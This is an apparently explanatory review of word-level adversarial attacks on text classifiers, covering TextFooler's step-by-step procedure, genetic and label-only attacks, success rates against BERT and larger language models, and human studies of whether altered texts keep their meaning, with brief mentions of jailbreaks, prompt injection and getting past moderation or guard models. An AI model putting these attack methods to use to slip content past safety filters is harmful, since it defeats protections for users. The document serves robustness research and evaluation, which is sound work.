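# Adversarial robustness of text models and safe deployment: what word-level attacks show

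## What it means for a text model to be robust

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its input to make it fail. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the discovery of such failures to 2004 in spam filters and to 2013 in neural networks that classify images. Research on such failures in neural networks that read text grew rapidly from around 2017. Much of it concerns one narrow kind of change, replacing words with near-synonyms.

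Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, attacked a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Their program changed five words in one negative review: "terrible" became "horrific" twice and "horrifying" once, "considered" became "regarded", and "kids" became "youngsters". To a human reader the complaint is the same, but the network's classification changed from negative with 78% confidence to positive with about 60%.

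Few people would gain from fooling a model that classifies film reviews, and a misclassified review does little harm. But some people want to get their text past a moderation filter. If the filter blocks someone's threat or scam, they can reword it and post it again, and they need only one version to pass. High average accuracy on ordinary posts is therefore weak evidence of how well the filter will work against them.

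### Terms and measures

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong, even though the correct answer has not changed. A word-level attack, such as TextFooler, is an algorithm that searches for word replacements with this effect. The perturbation set defines which replacements the attacker may use, and contains every permitted altered version of an input.

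Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, gave each word of a text its own list of substitutes, which includes the word itself. The perturbation set *B(x)* of a text *x* contains every text formed by picking one entry from each list. To build the lists, they took up to eight neighbours of each word in a space of word vectors (lists of numbers that place words of similar use close together) and dropped neighbours that made the sentence improbable. A ten-word sentence with eight substitutes for each word has 9<sup>10</sup> versions, about 3.5 billion, and the film reviews they used had a median of 10<sup>31</sup>. *S-GBT* (2026) still requires the label to stay correct for every combination of synonyms, as Jia and colleagues did.

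A threat model specifies what the attacker may change and know, what resources they may use, and what counts as success. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, warn that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible to refute or trivially false. In the threat model for the film-review attack, the attacker wants to flip the label the model assigns to a review and may replace up to 20% of the words. They can submit texts and see the label and confidence score, but do not know the model's architecture, parameters or training data.

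An attacker with white-box access knows everything about the model, including its parameters. One with black-box access knows little or nothing about how the model works inside, and NIST uses "gray-box" for everything in between. Black-box attacks resemble what an outsider can do to a commercial service, while white-box attacks show how badly a model can fail. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, since nobody can count on keeping its design secret. Cryptographers call this Kerckhoffs's principle. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence, and Carlini and colleagues think tests with any other kind have "very limited utility".

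Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share on which it is right for every member of the perturbation set:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{x' \in B(x_i)} \mathbf{1}[f(x') = y_i]$$

Here *f* is the model, *y<sub>i</sub>* is the correct label of test input *x<sub>i</sub>*, and the bracketed term is 1 when the model is right and 0 otherwise. A single misclassified version among billions makes the minimum 0. Since the perturbation set includes the unaltered text, robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

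Carlini and colleagues insist on taking the minimum across attacks for each input before averaging over inputs. Suppose a model gets 100 texts right, one attack breaks 30 of them, and another attack breaks a different 30. Averaging separately for each attack gives 70% accuracy both times. Taking the minimum for each text first gives 40%, which is the model's accuracy against an attacker who tries both.

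Attack success rate is the share of attempted inputs on which an attack achieves its goal. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, an explainer that accompanies a software library for such attacks, gives an example. A classifier labeled 157 of 200 film reviews correctly, a clean accuracy of 78.5%. An attack that garbles the spelling of words then caused it to mislabel 128 of those 157, a success rate of 81.5%. The classifier still labeled 29 reviews correctly, or 14.5% of the original 200. Papers sometimes report the success rate and sometimes the accuracy under attack, which have different denominators because attackers skip texts the model already got wrong.

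### What counts as a small change

For images, the perturbation set is easy to define numerically. A picture is a grid of numbers, and researchers commonly let the attacker change each pixel by at most a small amount, such as 8 steps on a scale of 255. The TextAttack page shows a photograph of a pig that a classifier mistakes for an airliner after a slight change. The change is too small for people to see, so the picture still clearly shows a pig.

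Any change to a text is visible, and changing one word can reverse its meaning. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with Shakespeare's "summer's day", which one substitution turns into a winter's day. The paper therefore defines a successful adversarial example as one that fools the model and also meets linguistic constraints. The altered text may have to keep its meaning, stay grammatical, differ from the original by only a few characters, or show no sign of tampering. Which constraints apply depends on the attacker. A student trying to get a plagiarised essay past a checker needs clean grammar, while people sharing pirated documents don't mind visible tampering.

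Even preserving a text's meaning is a proxy for preserving the correct answer. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning, but a classifier that separates modern from early modern English should change its output.

The image definition of robustness fits text poorly, even when distance is measured between word vectors. Text is discrete, and Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019) note in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* that methods for perturbing pixels, when applied to word vectors, produce points that match no word. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021) add in *The King is Naked* that this is true of almost every point in a small ball around a word's vector, so a model can fail a robustness test on inputs that do not exist. Word vectors also reflect the contexts in which words occur, so "good" and "bad" can lie close together.

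Attackers reduce, but don't eliminate, the second problem by using word vectors adjusted to push opposites apart. Jia and colleagues used such vectors to link each word to its neighbours, those to their own neighbours, and so on. Of 50,000 words, 19,122 ended up in a single group that included both "excellent" and "terrible". Because small changes in meaning can accumulate in this way, Jia and colleagues let the attacker replace each word only once, and always with a neighbour of the original word.

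Word replacement falls between smaller changes to characters and larger changes to whole sentences. A character-level attack might write "f4ntastic" for "fantastic" (an example from Roth, Gao and colleagues, *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, 2021) or insert invisible characters and look-alike letters. Readers correct most of these changes without noticing. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), which studies models that connect text with images, keeps to character changes because word changes so often disturb the meaning. A word-level attack might replace "movie" with "film", and some classification schemes, such as the one in *Modeling the Attack* (2025), also include inserting, deleting and reordering words. Sentence-level attacks rephrase the whole sentence. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska point out that a model that handles every synonym in "the movie was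 good" may still fail on "an enjoyable thriller".

Other attacks use unrestricted inputs, which have no original text to stay close to. These include jailbreaks, which get a model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse, and prompt injections, in which an attacker tries to divert a model from its user's task by hiding instructions in material it reads.

Enlarging the perturbation set can lower robust accuracy but never raise it, because the minimum is taken over more texts. If an attacker can break a model with synonyms alone, an attacker who can also make other changes can break it too. But a model that withstands every synonym swap may still fail on a paraphrase. Carlini and colleagues defend the study of tiny pixel changes in a similar way. They argue that real attackers rarely limit themselves to such changes, but a model that fails on them will almost certainly fail against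 more realistic attacks.

### Bounds from above and from below

A film review can have 10<sup>31</sup> versions once word substitutions are allowed, which is too many to check. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) points out that exhaustive checking is feasible only when the attacker may change very few words. A text of 100 words with eight substitutes for each has about 318,000 versions with at most two changes, which a computer can check, but about 2.5 trillion with at most five.

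Researchers estimate robust accuracy by bounding it from above and below. An attack gives an upper bound, because the model is not robust on any text the attack breaks, and a better attack may break some of the others. Benchmark robustness, the score on a fixed set of altered texts, has the same limitation. A certificate, which gives a lower bound, is a proof that a model's output stays correct over a stated perturbation set around one input. A text with a certificate is safe against every attack within that set, but a text without one may also be safe if the proof method was too crude to show it.

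In a hypothetical example, a model gets 94 of 100 texts right. An attack breaks 60 of these, leaving 34, and a proof shows that 20 of those are robust. Robust accuracy is therefore between 20% and 34%. The other 14 texts withstood the attack but are not proven robust. Only a stronger attack or proof can determine whether they are.

The gap between the two bounds varies widely. Jia and colleagues trained the same type of network on film reviews in three ways and computed both bounds on 1,000 test reviews. With ordinary training, robust accuracy was between 0.1% and 7.9%, so the network was fragile even at the upper bound. Adding randomly reworded reviews to the training data gave bounds of 0.3% and 35.2%, which do not show whether the attack was weak or the proof loose. Training the network specifically to make the proof succeed gave bounds of 74.2% and 75.0%, which locate robust accuracy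 to within one percentage point. These bounds hold only for the reviews and lists of substitutes used, and a certificate for one review does not guarantee robustness on another.

### Reasons to measure the worst case

Carlini and colleagues list three reasons for studying robustness. The most obvious is security, because some people who profit from a system's mistakes will try to cause them. Spam filters and detectors of sexual images have such users.

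Another reason to study adversarial robustness is to learn how badly a system can fail even if nobody attacks it. Random testing is poor at finding rare failures. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing it. Searching deliberately for failures may find one quickly, and if a thorough search finds none, that is good evidence that none will happen by chance.

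The remaining reason is scientific. On many tasks, models match people on ordinary inputs but do far worse after changes that hardly affect a person, which suggests that they reach their answers differently than people do.

An experiment by Yang and colleagues shows how far the worst case can lie from the average. They tested BERT, a widely used language model, on film reviews. Their search for word changes that would flip the model's verdict succeeded in more than 89.7% of cases, changing about 4.5 words on average. When they altered words at random instead, BERT stayed right on over 90% of the altered versions for more than 90% of the reviews. The damaging versions are a small share of the perturbation set and are scattered widely through it, so random changes seldom produce them, but a search can find them. A model that looks sturdy against sloppy writing can therefore be very weak against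 a deliberate attack.

### Wrong labels and harmful texts

Calculating a classifier's robust accuracy requires checking whether its answers are correct, which means comparing two labels. This works just as well when the classifier is a large language model. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) applies the familiar definition to that case, counting an altered sentence as adversarial if it keeps its meaning and the language model misclassifies it.

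A generative model produces free text, and it errs when that text is false or harmful. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this makes robustness much harder to define, because "harmful" has no formal definition. Early tests searched the output for certain strings of words. Later tests use a second language model to judge the output, but that model also makes mistakes and may be open to attack.

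The perturbation set, which keeps an attacker's input near an original, also loses its purpose when the attacker wants harmful output. The limit makes sense for image classifiers because replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog changes the right answer. But instructions for making a bomb are unacceptable whatever the prompt was, so there is no original the attacker must stay near, and researchers almost always let the attacker type anything.

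Some researchers think the problem is easier when a model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. Rando and colleagues answer that an attacker can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions, so it is hard to define what counts as avoiding an output and hard to test whether a model always does. They prefer work on small, precisely stated problems, and they concede that even robustness to tiny changes remains largely unsolved after a decade.

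Many deployed systems combine the two kinds of model. A guard model is a classifier that screens the inputs or outputs of another model for harmful content. Its errors are wrong labels, which can be counted, so the word-level measures apply to it directly. But people trying to get past it are not limited to replacing words with synonyms.

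## How word-substitution attacks work and what they achieve

Most word-level attacks are built from the same few parts. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the software library of that name, divides an attack into four components. The goal function defines success, which usually means that the model outputs any wrong label. The transformation generates possible changes, such as swapping a word for a near neighbour. Constraints rule out changes that alter the text too much, and the search method determines which of the remaining changes to try, and in what order.

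Morris and colleagues rebuilt 16 published attacks from interchangeable parts: a goal, a transformation, constraints and a search method. A researcher can take the transformation and search method of an attack on classifiers and give them a new goal, such as making a translation program change every word of its output. The transformation and constraints determine the perturbation set, which is the set of changes the attacker may make, and the search method determines how much of that set the attacker explores. A low success rate can therefore mean that the model is robust, that the attacker had few changes to choose from, or that the search was poor.

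### TextFooler step by step

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin et al., 2019) introduced TextFooler, a black-box attack that uses the model's labels and confidence scores. Later papers routinely use it as a baseline.

TextFooler begins by measuring how much each word matters. It deletes one word at a time, submits the shortened text, and records how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls:

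$$I_{w_i} = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i})$$

Here *F<sub>Y</sub>* is the model's score for the correct label *Y*, and the second term is its score for the text *X* without the word *w<sub>i</sub>*. If deleting the word changes the predicted label, the program also adds the increase in the new label's score. It then sorts the words by importance and sets aside function words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them would break the grammar.

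Next, the program takes the most important word and collects up to 50 of its nearest neighbours, using word vectors adjusted to keep opposites apart, and keeps only those with the same part of speech. It puts each one into the text and uses a separate model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, to check that the sentence is still similar enough to the original. It then runs the target model on the candidates that pass. If any of them flips the label, the program picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the replacement that lowers the model's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

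Take the review "A dull film with a predictable plot", and suppose that a classifier gives it a negative score of 0.90, where anything above 0.50 counts as negative. All the scores in this example are invented. Deleting the four content words one at a time gives:

| Deleted word | Negative score without it | Importance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| dull | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| predictable | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| plot | 0.86 | 0.04 |
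| film | 0.88 | 0.02 |

The program starts with "dull". Its neighbours include "boredom", which fails the part-of-speech check, and "blunt", which describes knives more naturally than films and fails the sentence check. Of the three remaining candidates, "boring" raises the negative score to 0.93, "lifeless" lowers it to 0.81 and "drab" lowers it to 0.68. None flips the label, so the program keeps "drab" and turns to "predictable". Replacing it with "unsurprising" gives a score of 0.39, and "foreseeable" gives 0.44. Both flip the label, and the program chooses "foreseeable" because the sentence encoder rates that version closer in meaning. The classifier now labels "A drab film with a foreseeable plot" positive.

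This took 13 queries: one for the original review, seven for the deletions (function words included) and five for the candidates. With 50 candidates for each of the four content words, the review would have about 6.8 million possible versions, but TextFooler would need at most 208 queries to complete its procedure.

This greedy search saves queries by never revising a choice. Once it has kept "drab", it never tries "lifeless" with a new word for "predictable", even if that pair would have worked better. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out in *LBA* that such a search narrows its options as it goes and can miss solutions.

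Jin and colleagues state that a replacement must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original word, where 1 means the two words' vectors point the same way, but the developers of TextAttack concluded from the released code and from tests that the real threshold was 0.5, the value that later studies describe. The lower threshold admits looser synonyms. The developers also found that the sentence check omitted a division by π, which made it stricter than its nominal setting. In both the published pseudocode and TextAttack's version, the sentence check compares each candidate with the current text, which may already contain replacements, so small shifts in meaning can add up.

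### Results against BERT

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 test items from each dataset. Their strongest target was BERT, which was one of the best text classifiers at the time. One task was textual entailment, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Task | Average length in words | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack | Words changed | Queries per text |
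| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Short film reviews (MR) | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| News topics (AG News) | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake-news detection | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| Entailment (SNLI) | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |

These accuracies correspond to attack success rates of about 80% to 96%. BERT was still more robust than older networks. A convolutional network's accuracy on the long film reviews fell from 89.2% to zero after the attack changed only 3.5% of the words.

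The fake-news figure combines two kinds of error. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make the model label a real article as fake, but much harder to make it label a fake article as real, the error that someone spreading false stories would want.

Without the sentence check, the attack lowered BERT's accuracy on short reviews further, to 6.2%, and needed 131 queries instead of 166. But the replacements were worse. In the phrase "melrose place", TextFooler replaced "place" with "spot" when it used the check and with "mise" when it didn't. Human readers have to judge whether the checked versions keep their original meaning.

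### Other ways to choose and combine replacements

HotFlip, a forerunner that Ebrahimi and colleagues introduced in 2017, needs white-box access because it uses the model's gradient, which describes how the model's error responds to small changes in the input. The attacker uses the gradient to estimate which swap would increase the error most, without having to submit every candidate to the model. The estimate is rough because replacing a whole word is not a small change.

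The genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues, which changed "terrible" to "horrific" in the film review described earlier, needs only the model's confidence scores. It keeps a population of 60 altered texts. To make each one, the program picks a word at random, finds up to eight near neighbours, uses a language model to keep the four that best fit the context, and inserts the one that most raises the score of the wrong label. It then breeds the texts for up to 20 rounds. Texts that come closer to fooling the model are more likely to become parents. Each child takes each word at random from one of its two parents, and the program then changes one more word.

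Breeding can combine useful changes from different texts, and a bad early choice in one text does not ruin the others. Against a recurrent network, an older type of model that reads a text word by word, the attack succeeded on 97% of film reviews and changed 14.7% of the words on average. It succeeded on 70% of entailment items, where the attacked sentence had only about nine words.

The genetic attack's drawback is the number of queries it needs. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) compared it with TextFooler on long film reviews classified by BERT. The genetic attack used 6,493 queries per review and reduced accuracy to 45.7%, while TextFooler used 1,134 and reduced it to 13.6%. This doesn't prove that TextFooler's greedy search is better in itself, because the genetic attack's result comes from only 50 reviews and, in its original settings, that attack considers eight neighbours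 per word while TextFooler considers 50.

PWWS, which Ren and colleagues published in 2019, takes its replacements from WordNet, a dictionary that groups English words by meaning. It ranks words by how much they matter to the prediction and replaces them greedily. A WordNet synonym is less likely than a neighbour in a word-vector space to be an opposite or a merely related word. But many words have several senses, and according to Morris and colleagues' catalogue, PWWS does not check whether a synonym suits the sentence.

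BERT-Attack gets its replacements from BERT, a language model that learned by filling in blanks and can therefore propose words that fit the context. Li and colleagues give BERT the whole text once and take its most likely words at each position. They leave the original word visible because, if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", BERT might propose "dog" instead. On long film reviews, BERT-Attack reduced the target model's accuracy to 11.4% by changing 4.4% of the words. It used 454 queries, fewer than half as many as TextFooler.

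The replacements are usually fluent, but words that fit the same gap can differ in meaning. BERT does not separate synonyms from antonyms, so for reviews Li and colleagues had to filter out antonyms with a dictionary. The method can also produce non-words when it reassembles rare words from fragments. A low query count does not guarantee speed, because the attacker must also run computations of their own. TextAttack's developers warn that their version of BERT-Attack is "super slow".

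*BAE* (2020) presents an attack that hides part of the text and uses BERT to fill the gap. It can insert new words as well as replace old ones. This gives the attacker more options, but the altered text is less closely tied to the original meaning.

Morris and colleagues ran several of these attacks against one small recurrent network that classified film reviews with 77.3% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 64.6% under HotFlip, 25.5% under BAE and 2.2% under TextFooler. The attacks differ in the replacements they allow as well as in how they search, so these figures can't be used to rank the search methods. But accuracy varied so much between attacks that a statement such as "the model keeps 65% accuracy under attack" means little unless the attack is named.

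### Attacks on larger language models

These early experiments used models that were small by later standards. BERT has 110 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, while large language models have billions. In *TF-Attack*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran the same attacks on LLaMA-2, a seven-billion-parameter model they had further trained as a classifier. On long film reviews, TextFooler succeeded in 83.3% of attempts and BERT-Attack in 84.2%, similar to their rates against BERT.

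The larger model mainly slowed the attack. TextFooler took 1,034 seconds per review on LLaMA-2, compared with 32 on BERT, because each query ran a much larger network. Attackers could not easily avoid this delay by reusing examples made against a smaller model. Of the altered reviews that BERT-Attack produced against BERT, only 8.7% also fooled LLaMA-2, and 12.6% fooled ChatGPT.

Later experiments give no sign that size alone protects a model. Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, trained models to detect hateful or biased text and attacked them with TextFooler and a gradient-based method. Averaged over the two attacks, success rates were 44% to 49% on the standard BERT and 40% to 68% on three models with 1.5 to 2.7 billion parameters (GPT-2 XL, Gemma 2B and Phi-2).

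Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, attacked six models by using a greedy search to replace words with WordNet synonyms. On long film reviews, the attack succeeded 98% of the time against the largest model, Meta's Llama 3, with about 430 queries per success. The result was almost the same for a slimmed-down BERT, at 99% and 425 queries. On news topics, the attack succeeded 67% of the time against Llama 3 and 73% against the small model, with about 155 queries each.

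The attacks reached these high rates with no limit on how many words they could change. On news topics, the attack on Llama 3 replaced 28% of the words. Belde and colleagues measured how similar the altered texts were to the originals without having people read them.

All these attacks rely on confidence scores, which many commercial services do not provide. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes one workaround, a version of TextFooler that asks a chat model how sure it is and uses the confidence stated in its answer instead of the score. The attacker can alter the user's question, the developer's standing instructions or the worked examples in the prompt.

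The attack by Guo and colleagues uses only the label, with no score. It replaces random words with synonyms until the label flips, then restores as many of the original words as it can. It then repeatedly proposes a different synonym for one of the words still changed. The attack keeps a tally of the positions where changes have flipped the label, and uses it with measures of similarity and fluency to estimate how likely each proposal is to be worth a query. Unlike a greedy search, it can return to a position it has already changed.

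The attack could make up to 50 queries for a short film review and 200 for a longer Yelp review of a business. On the short reviews, it succeeded about 91% of the time against BERT, 90% against LLaMA-2, 97% against Vicuna (a chat model derived from LLaMA) and 72% against a version of GPT-4o-mini. On the long reviews, the rates were 97%, 63%, 75% and 51%, in the same order.

GPT-4o-mini was the hardest model to fool. Successful attacks on long reviews changed 22% of the words for GPT-4o-mini, compared with 8% for BERT. The random start determines the success rate, so three older label-only attacks that shared it succeeded equally often. Guo and colleagues improved on those attacks by preserving more of the original text, since the older attacks changed 31% to 35% of the words in the long reviews.

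The label-only attack also needed far fewer queries than TextFooler. With 50 queries for a short review, TextFooler fooled BERT only 14% of the time, even though it had access to confidence scores. It uses many of its queries to rank the words before it tries a single replacement.

The table compares the attacks on long reviews. For TextFooler and BERT-Attack, the success rate follows from the accuracies before and after the attack.

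| Study | Model | Reviews | Success rate | Queries per text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jin and colleagues (TextFooler) | BERT | Film | 85% | 1,134 |
| Li and colleagues (BERT-Attack) | BERT | Film | 87% | 454 |
| Belde and colleagues | Llama 3 | Film | 98% | about 430 |
| Guo and colleagues | BERT | Business | 97% | at most 200 |
| Guo and colleagues | LLaMA-2 | Business | 63% | at most 200 |
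| Guo and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Business | 51% | at most 200 |

The studies used different constraints, so small differences between rows mean little. But the attacks needed only a few hundred queries, and no access to model parameters, to fool much larger models on at least half of the reviews.

*RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number of queries much further by using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The program proposes replacement words and gets a larger reward the further the target model's confidence in the correct label falls, so it learns the weak points of that particular model. During an attack, it finds the most influential positions by deleting words, as TextFooler does, and changes at most three.

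On three sets of entailment problems, Chen and colleagues' trained attacker reduced BERT's accuracy to between 0.8% and 2.0%, using an average of 13 to 16 queries. TextFooler had reduced it to between 4.0% and 9.6%, using 60 to 86 queries. The average for the trained attacker excludes the queries used to train it, so it counts only those needed for each attack after training.

The attacker also had much more freedom, because it could insert any item from BERT's vocabulary without having to use synonyms or correct grammar. Chen and colleagues designed a reward for preserving meaning but gave it zero weight in the final version. In one example, the attacker changed the full stop after "people" to the letter "g", and BERT no longer predicted that the sentence followed from the other one. Even before training, the attacker cut BERT's accuracy to between 2.1% and 5.7%, so training accounts for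 only a few percentage points of the drop. Much of the advantage over TextFooler probably comes from the larger set of allowed changes.

The entailment experiments used only BERT. Chen and colleagues also tried the method on harmful requests to three generative models, of which GPT-5.4-mini was the hardest to break overall. They left out more advanced commercial models because the providers ban accounts that send such prompts. No study described here measured how often synonym attacks succeed against the strongest models of late 2026.

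### What successful and failed searches prove

An attack that succeeds on 85% of reviews proves that each of those reviews has a damaging version in its perturbation set, provided that the correct answer hasn't changed. A developer can't infer from this how often users will run into such versions. Jin and colleagues repeated the attack on BERT but picked the words to change at random, keeping the replacement method and the share of changed words the same. Accuracy then fell only to 68.3% on short reviews and 80.8% on news topics, compared with 11.5% and 12.5% under the full attack. They still chose the most harmful replacement for each word, which ordinary writers have no reason to do. To estimate the failure rate in use, a developer would need a sample of what people actually write, and would need to know how many of them are trying to fool the model and how many attempts they get.

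A failed attack doesn't prove that the model is robust on a given text, because a better search may still succeed. Alzantot and colleagues also ran a greedy version of their genetic attack, which used the same replacement step but didn't combine candidate texts to make new ones. It succeeded on 52% of film reviews, so a tester who ran only this version would have counted the other 48% as robust. The genetic attack succeeded on 97% under the same limit on changed words.

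## Do the altered texts still mean the same? Studies with human readers

An attack program counts a success when the model's label stops matching the label in the dataset. The count is valid only if the dataset's label is still correct for the altered text, which the program can't check. In one film review, TextFooler replaced "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" with "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT changed its label from positive to negative. Many readers would also call the altered review negative. If they are right, BERT made no mistake and the altered text is not an adversarial example.

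Reported success rates therefore depend on people judging whether the altered texts keep their meaning, but the inventors of these attacks rarely asked many people. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reviewed 16 earlier papers and found that three involved no human readers. Jin and colleagues had two people check TextFooler's output.

### Stricter limits on meaning

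Morris and colleagues, who proposed the four linguistic constraints described earlier, tested TextFooler and the genetic attack on three of them: meaning, grammar and signs of tampering. They left out the fourth, character overlap with the original, because a computer can measure it easily. For each attack and dataset, they took 100 successful examples and showed each to ten crowd workers next to the original, with the differences highlighted. The workers rated how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70, both below the average of 4 that Morris and colleagues proposed as the minimum for a valid example.

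Ratings depend on how the question is worded. When researchers ask how "similar" two texts are, as earlier studies often did, people tend to give high scores to texts that share most of their words, even if the meanings differ.

Morris and colleagues also showed workers a mix of original and altered short reviews and asked which ones a computer had changed. The workers picked out 57% of the altered reviews and wrongly suspected 19% of the originals. In half of TextFooler's examples, a grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original.

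The researchers then tightened TextFooler's limits until readers agreed, on average, that the altered texts kept their meaning. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of 0.98 between sentences, and rejected any change that the grammar checker flagged. They did not collect meaning ratings for the two entailment datasets.

| Dataset | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
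| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews (MR) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Entailment (SNLI) | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Entailment (MNLI) | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

One attack that passes the stricter test changed "film" to "films" in the review "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd." BERT's label then went from negative to positive. This is a real error, because no reader would think the review had become favourable.

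Morris and colleagues concluded that models are relatively robust to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. A weak search explains little of the drop in attack success under strict limits. Under the same limits, the genetic search succeeded on 12.0% of short film reviews and TextFooler's greedy search on 10.6%, even though the genetic search used about 160 times as many queries.

But the strict limits also exclude some good replacements. In a negative review, TextFooler changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", and BERT then labeled the review positive. Most people would probably accept that change, but the stricter attack failed to fool BERT on this review. The limit on word similarity accounts for most of the drop in the attack's success rate. When the researchers removed that limit and kept the others, the rate rose to between 53% and 87%.

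### Rating one replacement at a time

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, suspected that people who compare two long texts overlook bad replacements. They therefore showed crowd workers one replacement at a time, with a few words of context on each side. They collected 100 replacements from each of four attacks on BERT, and five workers rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that each one preserved the meaning. A replacement counted as acceptable if its average rating was above 5 ("somewhat agree"). Of TextFooler's replacements, 24% were acceptable, compared with 13% of PWWS's, 7% of BERT-Attack's and 3% of BAE's.

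Crowd workers can also misjudge meaning. In a trial run with pairs of single words, many agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves a sentence's meaning. Hauser and colleagues then added a note explaining that fitting the same context is not enough to preserve meaning, and included test items to catch careless workers.

Most attacks change several words, and Hauser and colleagues call an attack valid only if every replacement is acceptable. They estimated the share of valid attacks with the formula

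$$p(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_{i} p(i)\,q^{\,i}$$

where *p(i)* is the share of successful attacks that change *i* words and *q* is the share of acceptable replacements. For TextFooler, *q* is 0.24. An attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of being valid. With two independent replacements, the chance is 0.24 × 0.24, or about 6%, and with three it is about 1%. Few attacks are that short. When Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler on their training texts, only 11% of the successful examples for news articles and 26% for business reviews differed from the original by one or two words. Adding up all lengths, they estimated that about 4% of TextFooler's successes are valid and about 1% of BAE's. This is the basis for their claim that 96% to 99% of successful attacks are invalid.

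The formula assumes that the replacements in a text are independent, which Hauser and colleagues admit is false. They think the error makes their estimate too generous. The last replacement in an attack tends to be milder than the earlier ones, and unequal rates lower the product. If one replacement is acceptable 10% of the time and another 38%, the average is 24%, but both are acceptable only about 4% of the time, compared with about 6% if each rate were 24%. Readers may also become less willing to accept a text as more words are changed.

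The error could also go the other way, because acceptable replacements may cluster in texts full of words with close synonyms. If each of two replacements is acceptable 24% of the time, the chance that both are can be anything from zero to 24%, depending on how the two are correlated. The formula also uses the same rate for short and long attacks, although short attacks might contain better replacements. The 4% figure is therefore uncertain. But even if acceptable replacements always occurred together, about three-quarters of two-word attacks would contain a replacement that readers reject.

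Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, traced the bad replacements to the lists that the attacks draw on. In "I highly recommend it", PWWS could replace "recommend" with "commend", which fits, but also with "urge", which WordNet lists under a different sense. Of about 26,600 words that PWWS had replaced in news texts, only 20.2% were replaced with synonyms in the right sense, and 75.4% with synonyms in a wrong one. TextFooler's word vectors did worse, with an average of only 1.2 synonyms in any sense among a word's 30 nearest neighbours.

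This standard is stricter than a reader's, because a word can suit a sentence even if WordNet doesn't list it as a synonym. Chiang and Lee used software to identify each word's sense and did not ask people about the replacements outside WordNet's lists. Their count explains why so many replacements are poor, but it doesn't measure the exact share that readers would reject.

Chiang and Lee also tested the automatic checks that should catch bad replacements. TextFooler's sentence encoder gave similarity scores of roughly 0.80 or more even after they replaced up to ten words with random common ones, and it scored opposites almost as highly as synonyms. The grammar checker that Morris and colleagues used also missed most errors. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.4 verbs per text into the wrong form, it reported about one error.

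A high similarity threshold favours replacing a word with another form of the same word, such as "film" with "films". As a result, the stricter version of TextFooler often produces ungrammatical verb forms, as Chiang and Lee found. These texts fail a strict test of validity, but readers can still understand them, and a model that changes its prediction because of a verb ending has made a mistake.

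Researchers can preserve a text's meaning better by choosing an attack's settings carefully. *PromptRobust* (2023), a benchmark of altered instructions for language models, tuned its word-level attacks to limit changes in meaning, and five raters accepted at least 85% of the altered instructions as equivalent to the originals. The sample also included character-level changes, which readers usually find easier to undo.

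### A simple defence and its missing test

Hauser and colleagues first showed how much TextFooler benefits from comparing each new version of a text only with the previous one. When they compared each version with the original instead, the attack's success rate fell from 85% to 25% on news topics and from 90% to 49% on business reviews, with no change to BERT.

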